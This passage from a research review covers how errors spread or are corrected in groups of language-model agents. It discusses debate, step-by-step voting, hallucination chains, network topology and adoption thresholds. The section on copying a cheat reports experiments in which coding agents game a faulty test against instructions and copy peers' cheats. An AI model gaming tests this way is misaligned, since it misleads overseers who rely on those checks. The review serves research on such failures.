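which is exactly where it started. In a particular debate the share does move. It rises to 80% if all five answers are right, and falls to 53% if only one is. But the rises and falls cancel on average. A quantity whose expected next value equals its current value is called a martingale, and Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is one, provided it equals the average belief of the agents it reads.

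In this model, debate makes agents agree more often but does not make them more accurate, and agreement reduces the value of a later vote. If the agents always ended up unanimous, their vote would be right only as often as a single agent. Voting before the debate uses the agents' answers while those answers are still independent.

The proof assumes that agents count answers and weight them equally. Average accuracy would rise over the debate if right answers came with more convincing reasons, as in the download problem, and fall if wrong answers were more persuasive. Choi and colleagues report that the average accuracy of their five agents stayed roughly flat from round to round, which supports the assumption. But their Qwen agents did worse at arithmetic after debating than a single agent did alone, which equal weighting doesn't readily explain.

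They also tested ways to bias the debate towards correct answers. When Qwen agents could not change an answer once they had it right, five rounds of debate reached an average accuracy of 83%. This requires knowing the answers in advance, so it only shows how much a perfect check would help. They also tried two practical versions. In one, agents kept any answer that matched the majority, and in the other, they adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both raised the accuracy of two-round debate to 76%, slightly below the 77% from voting without debate.

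### Voting at every step

If independent votes account for most of the correction, a system can correct more errors by voting more often. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that votes on every step of a long task. The paper tests MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$ moves, or 1,048,575.

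An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will, on average, make its first mistake after about 100 steps. In ordinary long runs, that mistake also makes further mistakes more likely. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which covers software engineering, computer use and scientific work, reports that one wrong step makes the next about 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong.

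MAKER splits the task into single moves and gives each move to fresh agents. Each agent receives the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. It doesn't see the rest of the history or the other agents' answers to the same step. The system collects answers until one leads every other by $k$ votes, then passes only that answer to the next step.

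The system also discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, rather than trying to repair it. Meyerson and colleagues found that such answers were often a sign of confusion. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (word fragments) were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones.

The chance that a vote goes the right way follows from a simple comparison. Assume the worst case, in which all wrong votes go to the same rival answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The swapped sequence ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead. It contains $k$ more wrong votes and $k$ fewer right ones than the original, so its probability is $((1-p)/p)^k$ times as large. This holds for every such sequence, and the chance of choosing correctly is therefore

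$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}.$$

Raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of finishing without an error. The table shows the result for $p = 0.99$.

| Required lead, $k$ | Chance of a wrong choice at one step | Chance that a million steps are all right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% |
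| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Each increase of one in the required lead makes a wrong choice about 99 times rarer and adds only about one vote per step. The lead a task requires therefore grows with the logarithm of its length. The number of votes stays this low only if the task is split finely. An agent asked for 1,000 moves at once, at 99% accuracy per move, would get the whole sequence right about once in 23,000 attempts, so a vote would hardly ever include two matching correct answers.

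In the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model even by 2025 standards, with $k = 3$. The run completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. With a per-step error rate of one in 1,000, the formula gives about a 99.9% chance of an error-free run.

Errors on the same step were not fully independent. In a preliminary test, the model attempted each of 10,000 sampled steps twice and got no step wrong both times. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independence would predict. Discarding badly formatted answers removed some of these double errors. One step still took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

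Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer program can solve the Towers of Hanoi. They chose the puzzle to test whether agents can carry out a known plan over a very long run, and they supplied the plan. The method can work on other tasks only if someone knows how to break the task into small steps, a program can tell when two answers match, and the right answer at every step is more likely than any single wrong one.

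That last condition can fail even in a similar puzzle. *LEAD* (2026) tested step-by-step voting on Checkers Jumping, in which two sets of checkers swap places, and reports that on certain hard steps the model kept converging on the same wrong answer and more votes didn't help. Under the formula, if the right answer gets 40% of the votes and one rival gets the rest, the right answer wins 23% of the time with $k = 3$ and less than 2% with $k = 10$. One such step is enough to make a million-step run fail.

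Rule-based bookkeeping or long multiplication might meet these conditions. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, using agents that also vote on how to split the problem. A research report is much less suitable, because nobody can list its steps in advance and two good paragraphs rarely match. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) applies ideas from error-correcting codes to groups of agents and finds a structural match with MAKER. Its theory doesn't cover general debate, because agents in a debate can send persuasive, confident messages that are wrong.

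### Correction by reading and rewriting

When agents write prose or plans, correction usually depends on one agent reading another's claim and changing it. *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that conversations between agents can move them towards the truth. Ten agents running gpt-3.5-turbo played people with different backgrounds. Each was assigned a starting opinion on a claim, such as that global warming is a conspiracy, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). These opinions were evenly spread and averaged 0. In each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet about the claim, and another read it and reported its own opinion.

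Across 15 topics with well-established answers, the average opinion of false claims fell to −1.33, and that of true claims rose to +0.52. The difference in size suggests that the agents also tended somewhat to reject any claim they discussed. If the effect of truth was equally strong for true and false claims, it moved opinions about 0.9 points towards the correct answer, and the general tendency to disagree lowered them by about 0.4.

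The drift probably comes more from the model's training than from the conversation. A model that has learned that global warming is real will tend to return to that view after a prompt assigns it the opposite one. This would also explain why Choi and colleagues saw no drift, since their agents began with the model's own answers and had no assigned opinion to abandon. Agents reading a new trial report would have no such knowledge from training.

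Instructions could also weaken the effect. When Chuang and colleagues told the agents to dismiss anything that contradicted their beliefs, the average for true claims ended at −0.10, and opinions stayed about as spread out as at the start. Later work further limits how far the result applies. In 2024, Ju and colleagues found that one agent with altered knowledge led many others to give false answers to factual questions.

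Chains of more recent models showed a clearer form of correction. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. The agents wrote about ten subjects, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer.

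To measure hallucination, Jamshidi and colleagues split each answer into single factual claims and gave each claim two scores between 0 and 1. One depends on how closely the claim matches the nearest entry in a list of reference facts, with a penalty for resembling known patterns of hallucination. The other is a language model's estimate of how likely the claim is to be false or unsupported. Averaging each score over the claims gives $H_{\text{rule}}$ and $H_{\text{LLM}}$, which they combine as

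$$H = w\,H_{\text{rule}} + (1-w)\,H_{\text{LLM}}.$$

The weight $w$ is higher when the reference facts cover the answer well, so a score of 0.27 doesn't mean that 27% of the claims are false. Factual accuracy is a separate measure of how well the claims agree with the reference facts.

The hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last in the three-agent chains, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains. But factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769 in the three-agent chains and by less than half a point in the two-agent chains.

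Jamshidi and colleagues traced individual claims from one agent to the next to see how both measures could fall. The next agent corrected 35% of the claims, made another 19% less wrong, and made 7% worse. It deleted 11%, and in nearly 4% of cases it distorted or removed a correct claim. Because the hallucination score is an average over the claims that remain, an agent can lower it by cutting doubtful statements, some of which will have been true.

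Part of this improvement may come from the difference between the two models, because the paper's averages imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote first in these chains and LLaMA always wrote third. Jamshidi and colleagues also ran three-agent chains in other orders. When GPT-5.3 wrote last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, compared with about 0.418 when it wrote first. So somewhat more than half of the original improvement remains when the same model writes both of the answers being compared. Factual accuracy in those chains was about 0.79, almost the same as when GPT-5.3 wrote first, which suggests that much of the lost accuracy came from having LLaMA write last.

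These agents had an advantage over those in the financial-report chain that Singh and Pawar studied. They could see the original question, which covered subjects their models had learned about in training, so they could answer it themselves and compare answers. The later agents in the financial chain never saw the company filings, so they could not tell a wrong figure from a right one.

Access to contrary evidence isn't always enough for agents to correct an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 72% of the failed runs it examined, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure occurred. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it.

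## The view that organisation decides the outcome

In the star-shaped groups that Xie and colleagues tested, a falsehood planted with the hub reached every agent, while one planted with a worker reached few of them. On the third view, results like this are typical. Groups have no general tendency to amplify or correct errors, and the outcome depends on which agents read each other's output, what role each agent has and where errors are checked.

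This view can explain much of the evidence for the other two. The reviewer that approved wrong figures in Singh and Pawar's chain never saw the filings, while the agents that corrected many claims in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains could see the original question. MAKER's agents voted without seeing one another's answers. In each case, a designer decided what the agents could read. But these studies also used different models, tasks and kinds of error, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of organisation. An experiment would need to rearrange the same agents to do that.

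### The same models in five arrangements

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment with nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2 and Claude Sonnet families, all since superseded. The later version of the paper covers 260 combinations of model, arrangement and test. It compares a single agent with groups, mostly of three or four agents, that had the same tools and the same total budget of text.

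In the independent groups, agents worked alone and a final step merged their outputs without cross-checking them. In the centralised groups, an orchestrator divided the task and checked the workers' results. Agents in the decentralised groups all debated one another. The hybrid groups had an orchestrator plus some direct links between workers.

Kim and colleagues define error amplification as a group's error rate divided by a single agent's. However, their best-known figures are for what they call trace-level amplification, which they derive by analysing the text of the agents' transcripts. The last column below is a rough estimate of the simpler ratio, calculated from the average success rates.

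| Arrangement | Trace-level amplification | Average success | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The table supports the claim that groups did worse when nothing checked the agents' work before the final step merged it. The figure of 17.2 does not mean that independent groups failed 17 times as often as a single agent, because a single agent already failed 53% of the time and no group could have failed even twice as often.

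A simple model shows why a check matters. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers $n$ agents that each do one subtask and make an error with probability $p$, where a single surviving error spoils the result. If a hub catches and removes each error with probability $d$, the group fails with probability

$$1-\bigl(1-(1-d)\,p\bigr)^n.$$

If four agents each do one subtask with a 5% error rate and nothing checks their work, the group fails 18.5% of the time, 3.7 times as often as one agent on one subtask. With a hub that catches three errors in four, the group fails 4.9% of the time. But one agent doing all four subtasks without a check would also fail 18.5% of the time. In this model, errors accumulate because there are more subtasks, whoever does them, and the benefit of centralisation comes entirely from the check.

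Checks worked better on some errors than on others. To classify failures, Kim and colleagues drew on *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which identifies 14 failure modes in three categories: poor specifications, misalignment between agents, and failures of verification. Kim and colleagues then measured four kinds of error in their own runs. Omissions of earlier information fell from 24.1% in independent groups to 8.3% in centralised ones, and contradictions fell from 16.8% to 9.1%. Numerical errors fell less, from 23.2% to 18.3%, and rose to 26.4% in hybrid groups, where rounding errors passed between agents. Hybrid groups also had the most coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at 12.4% compared with 1.8% in centralised groups.

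### When adding agents hurts

Fewer of these errors did not always mean a higher success rate. The next table gives a single agent's success rate on each test and the relative change when a group is used instead.

| Test | Single agent | Independent group | Centralised group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | about 0% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
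| Software engineering | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

Financial analysis suits a group because separate agents can study revenue, costs and the market, and an orchestrator can then combine their findings. The Minecraft test requires a sequence of crafting steps, each of which changes the materials available for the next. Agents that split this sequence must each keep track of what the others have done. Every kind of group did worse than a single agent on this test, and even the best, the hybrid, did 39% worse.

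Decentralised groups did better than centralised ones on web research and office tasks, with gains of 9% and 6% respectively. Debate therefore helped somewhat on tasks where a central check made almost no difference.

These comparisons partly measure how much groups lose by sharing a small token budget. Each trial had an average of 4,800 tokens for reasoning, however many agents took part, and a centralised group took about 28 turns, compared with seven for a single agent. Groups whose members each had a full budget might do better, though they would use more tokens.

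Kim and colleagues found no detectable link between trace-level amplification and success after accounting for other features, such as coordination overhead. They attribute most of the differences between arrangements to those other features. But they gave each arrangement a single value for each feature and used it on every test, which makes the features' effects very hard to separate. Their results are good evidence that organisation affects performance, but weaker evidence that it does so by controlling the spread of errors.

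The assignment of models to roles also mattered. On the web-research test, Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models from the same family. In all three families, centralised groups did better with strong workers and a weak orchestrator than with weak workers and a strong orchestrator. The strongest model may therefore be more useful as a worker, even when errors do the most harm at the orchestrator.

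### Links that carry corrections also carry errors

Niu and colleagues ask how many links a group should have, since the same link can carry a correction or an error. They combine a model of contagion with a model of voting.

The contagion part models how a single false claim spreads. An agent that receives the claim may reject it without repeating it, or adopt it and correct itself later. Let $q$ be the chance that an exposure leads to adoption, and $\tau$ the average number of exposures each link delivers while the sender holds the claim. If every agent has $k$ links, the number of agents holding the claim grows when $q\tau k$ is above 1. The product $q\tau$ corresponds to β/δ in Xie's model.

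In the voting part, each agent takes a majority vote between its own answer and those of its $k$ neighbours. The answers are independent and equally likely to be right. As in Condorcet's theorem, accuracy rises with the number of voters, so a target for accuracy sets a minimum number of neighbours, $k_\star$. If every agent has the same number of links, the group can meet the target and keep the error from growing only if

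$$k_\star \le k < \frac{1}{q\tau}.$$

When $q\tau k_\star$ is 1 or more, no such range exists. Irregular networks don't help, because every agent needs at least $k_\star$ links and the growth factor is always at least $q\tau$ times the average number of links.

Niu and colleagues give an example with 32 agents that are each right 65% of the time. To be right 90% of the time, an agent needs 16 neighbours. With $\tau$ at 0.12, the result depends on how readily agents adopt the claim:

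| Chance of adoption per exposure, $q$ | Links at which errors start to grow | Workable number of links |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 50 | 16 to 31 (all possible) |
| 1/3 | 25 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 12.5 | none |

In this model, an agent that has already checked the claim and remembers the result doesn't adopt the claim. If half the agents have checked it and remember the result, $q$ falls from 2/3 to 1/3, and networks with 16 to 24 links per agent become workable again.

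An outbreak can still occur below the threshold. In simulations with $q$ at 1/3, the error reached at least seven of the 32 agents in 4.6% of runs when each agent had 16 links, and in 19.6% when each had 30.

The upper limit on links disappears if each sender has a fixed message budget, because extra readers then reduce the sender's influence on each one. If a sender delivers $b$ exposures in total while it holds the claim, the growth factor is $qb$ however many readers it has. A designer can therefore add links to improve accuracy without making the error grow if $qb$ is below 1, but can't stop the growth by removing links if $qb$ is above 1. The number of links can still affect how far the error spreads. In simulations with $qb$ at 1.2, the chance of it reaching seven agents ranged from 15.8% to 28.2%, depending on the number of links.

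Which case applies depends on how the agents communicate. A post on a shared board can reach more readers without extra work by the sender, so the risk grows with the number of readers. An agent that writes separate messages under a limit is closer to the fixed-budget case. But the voting part assumes that every neighbour's answer arrives, even if the sender has divided its budget among many readers. In practice, a limit that reduces the flow of errors would probably reduce corrections too.

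The trade-off also assumes that agents pass on claims they have adopted from others. If they share only the answers they reached alone, each can take a vote and an error can travel only one link. Choi and colleagues found that voting before discussion usually beat voting after it, which fits this explanation.

Niu and colleagues' experiment with six grok-4.3 agents doesn't test the trade-off. The prompts gave a reliability for each report, and the model followed these figures in all 420 decisions. It adopted the error when its own source was rated 0.74 or 0.78, below the 0.80 shown for the false report, and answered "unsure" at 0.80. Two of the six reliability levels led to adoption, so exactly a third of exposed neighbours adopted the error. Each agent also answered only once, at its first exposure, so the experiment can't show whether repetition would have persuaded the agents that resisted.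 The limited final spread is therefore not evidence against the contagion formula on that point.

### A chain and a fully connected trio

*Contagion Networks*, by Zewen Liu, compares two arrangements of the same three agents, all running DeepSeek-chat. It tracks the agents' preferences among five problem-solving strategies, such as working step by step, and each agent has a weight for each strategy. An agent writes two responses using different strategies, another agent picks the better one, and the winning strategy's weight rises by 8% while the losing strategy's falls by 4%. One agent's influence on another is the relative change in the second agent's weights after 20 rounds.

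Liu reports a spectral radius of 1.39 for the fully connected trio, above the growth threshold of 1. In the chain, multiplying the influences over three steps left about 1.3% of the original. These averages come from four runs, though some pairwise results come from only two.

The sharp contrast comes largely from the choice of measures. Liu's matrix gives each agent an influence of 1 on itself, so any positive influence in both directions between agents pushes the spectral radius above 1. Each agent received two influences from other agents, averaging about 0.2 each, which gives roughly 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4. For the chain, Liu multiplies influences that are each well below 1, so the product has to shrink. Even when Liu replaced the evaluators with coin flips, the spectral radius was about 1.19.

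In a direct run of the fully connected trio, the diversity of the agents' strategies, measured as entropy, fell by 0.9% to 1.6% over 20 rounds. This small drop is consistent with agents reinforcing one another's preferences, but it is weak evidence of a cascade.

Liu also tested organising the evaluation as a majority vote, with three agents judging each pair of responses. Their influence on the recipient's weights was 69% lower than a single judge's, on average over four runs. The three judges had nearly identical preferences, so Liu attributes the reduction to averaging rather than to diversity.

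### Hubs in large populations

The experiments discussed so far used very small groups. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. They studied conventions with a game in which two agents each choose one of two words and score if their words match. Each agent remembers its last five interactions.

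The simulation used tables showing how likely each model was to choose each word, given the contents of its memory, because running a model for every choice would have been too expensive. The tables came from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, all older models. In earlier work, simulations with such tables closely matched runs with live models.

For three of the four models (all but Llama), populations agreed fastest when every agent could interact with every other. QwQ agents with four neighbours each took up to 12 times as long to agree as fully connected ones, while those with 16 neighbours took at most 1.8 times as long.

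The network usually affected how quickly agents agreed, but not which word they chose. In 42 combinations of model and word pair, the agents always reached agreement, and in 40 of these they favoured the same word on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. When 100,000 agents were fully connected, they always chose "she" over "he", but when each had four neighbours, they always chose "he".

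In one case, the network determined whether agents agreed at all. Fully connected Llama agents never settled on "young" or "old", while those with four fixed neighbours always did. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the neighbours before every interaction, the agents again failed to agree. Each agent still had four neighbours, so agreement depended on repeated contact with the same ones.

Passaro and colleagues then tested how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn an established convention. These agents always used the other word. In a population of 10,000 with a few highly connected hubs, the median share needed was 3% if the stubborn agents occupied the hubs, 16% if they were placed at random, and 35% if they had the fewest links.

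Hubs seem to get this power from taking part in more conversations. Under the simulation's main rule, each interaction takes place across a randomly chosen link, so an agent with ten times as many links takes part in ten times as many interactions. The stubborn agents have about 16% of all links in each of the three cases, according to a rough calculation from the paper's figures. If taking part in more conversations explains the result, limiting how much any one agent can say would protect a population as effectively as limiting that agent's links.

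Having fewer links did not reliably make a population safer. When stubborn agents were placed at random, they had to make up 29% of a fully connected Phi-4 population to overturn the word that Phi-4 favoured, but only 13% of a population in which each agent had four neighbours. For Llama, the shares were 24% and 31%. The simple contagion model would not predict the Phi-4 result, because in that model each extra link gives the error another route.

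Organisation sometimes mattered less than the model or the word. When each agent had four neighbours, the median share needed to overturn a favoured word ranged from 12% for GPT-4o to 42% for QwQ. For Llama, it took 31% to overturn the favoured word and 0.3% to overturn the other. These differences are larger than those between networks for the same model and direction. Because the game rewards agents for matching and neither word is true or false, its results apply more directly to shared habits and formats than to factual claims that an agent can check.

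### No arrangement is best for every task

The general claim that organisation decides the outcome may give a designer little help if the best arrangement changes from one task to another. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, centralised groups did best on financial analysis, decentralised groups on web research, and single agents on planning. The size of the gains also varied by model family.

Kim and colleagues reply that a designer doesn't need one arrangement that is always best if the right one for each case can be predicted. They fitted a statistical model to features of the task, the language model and the group. For combinations left out of the fitting, it correctly predicted the best of the five arrangements 87% of the time, compared with 54% for a version that used only the language model's capability and 20% for random choice.

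That is a good reply for familiar kinds of task, but the combinations left out came from tests that were also used to fit the statistical model. When Kim and colleagues left out a whole test, the statistical model predicted success rates on it poorly. Details of the group's organisation also added little to its predictions. A version using only the language model's capability and the numbers of tools and agents explained 36.0% of the variation in success, compared with 37.3% for the full version.

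The result that held up best in the study's statistical checks was that groups rarely gained much when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This rule held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test on software engineering and command-line tasks, though each combination used only 20 problems. A designer can apply the rule by trying a single agent first, but it predicts only whether a group is worth using, not which arrangement of agents will keep errors from spreading.

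## How readily agents adopt what their peers say or do

Xie and colleagues describe adoption with a single transmission probability, β, which is the same for the first peer an agent hears from and the fifth. Banerjee and Moghaddas measured how the chance of adoption changes as more peers endorse a claim, and found that one peer makes little difference. Vaid did much the same for cheating, and found that one peer is usually enough for an agent to adopt it.

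### An adoption curve for beliefs

The claims in the first study were forecasts of the next day's temperature in Boston. The model could not know the answer, and Banerjee and Moghaddas could make a claim less plausible just by changing the number. As described earlier, they calculated adoption from the model's internal scores for the words ADOPT and DECLINE. If $\ell_A$ and $\ell_D$ are those scores when $k$ of the agent's ten peers have accepted the claim, the probability of adoption is

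$$p(k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_A-\ell_D)}}.$$

Repeating this for every $k$ from 0 to 10 traces an adoption curve. The curves were S-shaped, so adoption was rare with few endorsements, rose steeply over a middle range and then levelled off.

The adoption threshold is the number of endorsing peers at which $p(k)$ reaches one half. For a plausible claim, Qwen2.5-3B had a threshold of three when the prompt described the peers as professional meteorologists, and 9.4 (interpolated between nine and ten peers) when it described them as people known for spreading rumours. When the prompt didn't describe the peers, Mistral-7B had a threshold of 2.1 for a forecast of 22°C, 5.2 for 35°C and 9.9 for 45°C.

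The agent's own instructions mattered even more. Agents with a credulous persona adopted a claim after one endorsement, and agents with a sceptical one never did, however many peers agreed. Background information also shifted the threshold. Agents were less ready to accept a forecast of 22°C if the prompt mentioned a heat wave. Banerjee and Moghaddas conclude that plausibility, source and persona all act through one quantity, which is how well a claim coheres with what the agent already believes. As evidence, they report that a single dimension captured 98% of the variation in Qwen's thresholds, but this is less striking because their calculation allowed for at most three dimensions.

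The S shape should be interpreted cautiously for two reasons. First, the formula above turns any steady rise in $\ell_A-\ell_D$ into an S, provided the difference starts well below zero and ends well above it. Second, the standard persona contained the sentence "If enough trusted peers accept a claim, you tend to accept it too", so the experiment shows that these models can follow a threshold rule, but not that they would have one without the instruction. Both models are also very small by current standards, so the numbers shouldn't be applied to the agents that companies now deploy.

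### Why the shape matters

An S-shaped curve is typical of complex contagion, in which a claim spreads only if several peers endorse it. The networks vulnerable to complex contagion differ from those vulnerable to simple contagion.

Suppose agents sit in a large ring, and each reads the three nearest agents on either side. Two adjacent agents hold a false claim, and any other agent adopts it only after reading two agents that hold it. The pair's neighbors read both of them and adopt the claim. Agents further along then also read at least two believers, so the claim spreads around the whole ring. If the links were random instead, still with six per agent, the two original believers would probably have no readers in common, and the claim would not spread. If one endorsement were enough, the claim would spread faster in the random network, because its links reach new agents more quickly.

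Banerjee and Moghaddas tested how a belief spreads among 30 agents, each with six neighbours. They gave about 12% of the agents a belief in a forecast of 36°C, which was borderline enough for the outcome to be uncertain, and ran the experiment 100 times on each type of network. On average, 67% of Qwen agents ended up with the belief in clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours tend to be one another's neighbours, compared with 43% in random ones. The gap was smaller for Mistral (83% against 65%) and for claims about commuting times (62% against 48%).

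If ordinary hallucinations spread like this, one agent's mistake would rarely get far, and the contagion model would overestimate the danger. Correlated errors would be a greater concern, because an agent could see several neighbours endorse the same mistake, for example after they all misread the same faint decimal point.

### Consensus that outlasts its cause

A threshold can also make a consensus hard to undo. Let $x$ be the share of agents that hold a claim, $p(x)$ the chance that an agent without it adopts it, and $r(x)$ the chance that an agent with it keeps it. If every agent can see the whole group,

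$$x(t+1) = r\bigl(x(t)\bigr)\,x(t) + p\bigl(x(t)\bigr)\,\bigl(1-x(t)\bigr).$$

This has the same form as the contagion equation, but with the recovery rate δ replaced by $1-r(x)$, which can fall as the claim gains support. If agents almost never adopt a claim that nobody holds and almost never drop one that everybody holds, then both unanimous rejection and unanimous acceptance are stable. The group's history determines which one it ends up in, a property known as hysteresis.

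Banerjee and Moghaddas also measured how readily agents give up a belief. They told each agent that it already held the belief and how many peers still accepted it, then asked it to choose MAINTAIN or ABANDON. They then added agents that never gave up the belief, raising their share of a 30-agent population in steps from zero to 40% before lowering it again. As the share rose, the other agents eventually adopted the claim. They all kept it as the share fell, even after the last permanent believer was gone, and plausible and implausible claims persisted equally well. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that permanent believers had to make up about 7% of the population for the others to adopt a plausible claim, and about 30% for an implausible one.

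Banerjee and Moghaddas conclude that a false consensus could be much harder to remove than to prevent, but their experiment didn't test how a group responds to contrary evidence. They removed the agents that had pushed the belief without giving the others a reason to doubt it, such as a thermometer reading. An agent in a unanimous group read only that all ten of its peers still agreed. The result supports the narrower claim that a consensus can persist after its original source is removed, so shutting down the agent that started an error may not correct the group.

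### Copying a cheat

Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. About four-fifths ran on gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test and an instruction not to cheat. In most conditions, it could also read a record of its teammates' submissions.

One example had a large effect on all three models in the experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats.

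| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

These figures show no sign that agents need more than one example before they copy. The later examples added less than simple contagion would predict, where each example gives an agent a separate and equal chance of copying. On that model, three examples of cheating would have raised gpt-5.6-terra's rate to about 89%. Some agents apparently refuse however many examples they see, or refuse on particular problems.

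Rejecting cheats only partly stopped agents from copying them. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying by gpt-5.6-luna fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, a reviewer agent approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 still cheated.

Vaid suggests that agents may copy code because they take the label "accepted" as permission, or because the code shows them how to pass a test that no correct solution can pass. Both explanations probably hold to some extent, since the same code spread more widely when marked as accepted but still spread when marked as rejected, with the method still visible. The false proofs in the DeepMind research swarm also worked and had the grader's approval.

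Warnings from honest agents were more effective, provided they came early enough. With an unlabelled cheat in the record, one warning in the team chat reduced the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18. In a separate experiment, one cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when there was no warning, 12 when there was one warning and 2 when there were two. But when the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. A note in the record from an honest agent explaining that it had abandoned the task made almost no difference. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) also found that a brief warning in an agent's standing instructions made it nearly immune to ideas designed to spread between agents.

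The cheating also carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. Most of the effect was therefore lost when the first agent's context was summarised.

### Networks of 256 agents

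Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Warnings from the honest agents held it to 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

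The planted agent did not cause all of this cheating. It had six neighbours, about 3% of the 191 agents free to choose, so it could not have caused most of the 11% who cheated in the first round. Vaid noticed that some agents cheated before any neighbour had, and ran a follow-up. With only honest code in view, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none when the record was empty, so seeing honest work fail was enough to prompt some agents to cheat.

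This also affects the comparison between 44% and 2%. At least 8% of agents without a cheating neighbour must have cheated in that first round, so the 2% has to be an average that includes conditions where cheating was rarer. The gap is good evidence that cheating clusters among neighbours, but the experiments that changed only the record are better evidence of how much cheating results from exposure.

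On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, although the model, the rule and the planted cheater's behaviour were the same as before. So no single β describes gpt-5.6-luna, even within programming problems with faulty tests.

### Who the peers are

An agent's response also depends on how the prompt describes its peers. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) questions along with the same wrong answer from seven peers. Without labels, the models switched to the wrong answer in 13.3% of cases. The rate was 17.4% when the prompt described both the model and its peers as AI assistants, and 11.8% when it described the peers as human. When the prompt used a meaningless division into blue and green groups, and the wrong answer came from the other colour, the rate was only 4.2%. The models had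 no better reason to doubt the answer in that case, so the lower rate reflects a reaction to the colour rather than good judgement.

A correct peer did not reliably help either. When a model's own group was wrong and a member of the other group gave the right answer, the model followed its group 21.4% of the time on average, compared with 16.7% when nobody objected. Adding an outside checker might therefore increase errors, at least with models that answer immediately. Asking the models to reason first removed most of these group effects.

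Role labels had less influence in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026), which compared them with actual differences between models. Populations of 48 agents judged 20 medical statements, such as a claim that a drug treats asthma, over ten rounds. From the second round on, each agent first read how many of its neighbours agreed, disagreed or were unsure, and what their roles were. Every agent ran an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, either the general model or one of 14 trained further in a field such as medicine or chemistry. The paper's first version covered 1,280 simulations, and a later version covers 2,560.

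Labelling a general model a physician or a mathematician made its opinion vary more from round to round but hardly changed the group's level of agreement. Agreement grew more in groups with specialist models, where the share of agents holding the most common view rose by 17 to 19 percentage points over a run, compared with three or four points for general models with random roles. Whether a specialist's label matched its training made no detectable difference.

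Much of that contrast comes from how much the agents agreed at the start. Copies of one model mostly agree before they interact, and in 65% of the runs with role labels alone, agreement was complete from the start and could not rise. The mixed groups began at around 70% agreement and never reached the level of the uniform groups. Savcisens and colleagues show that different models bring different opinions into a group, while role labels mostly don't. They measured agreement, not accuracy, so a larger shift is neither good nor bad in itself.

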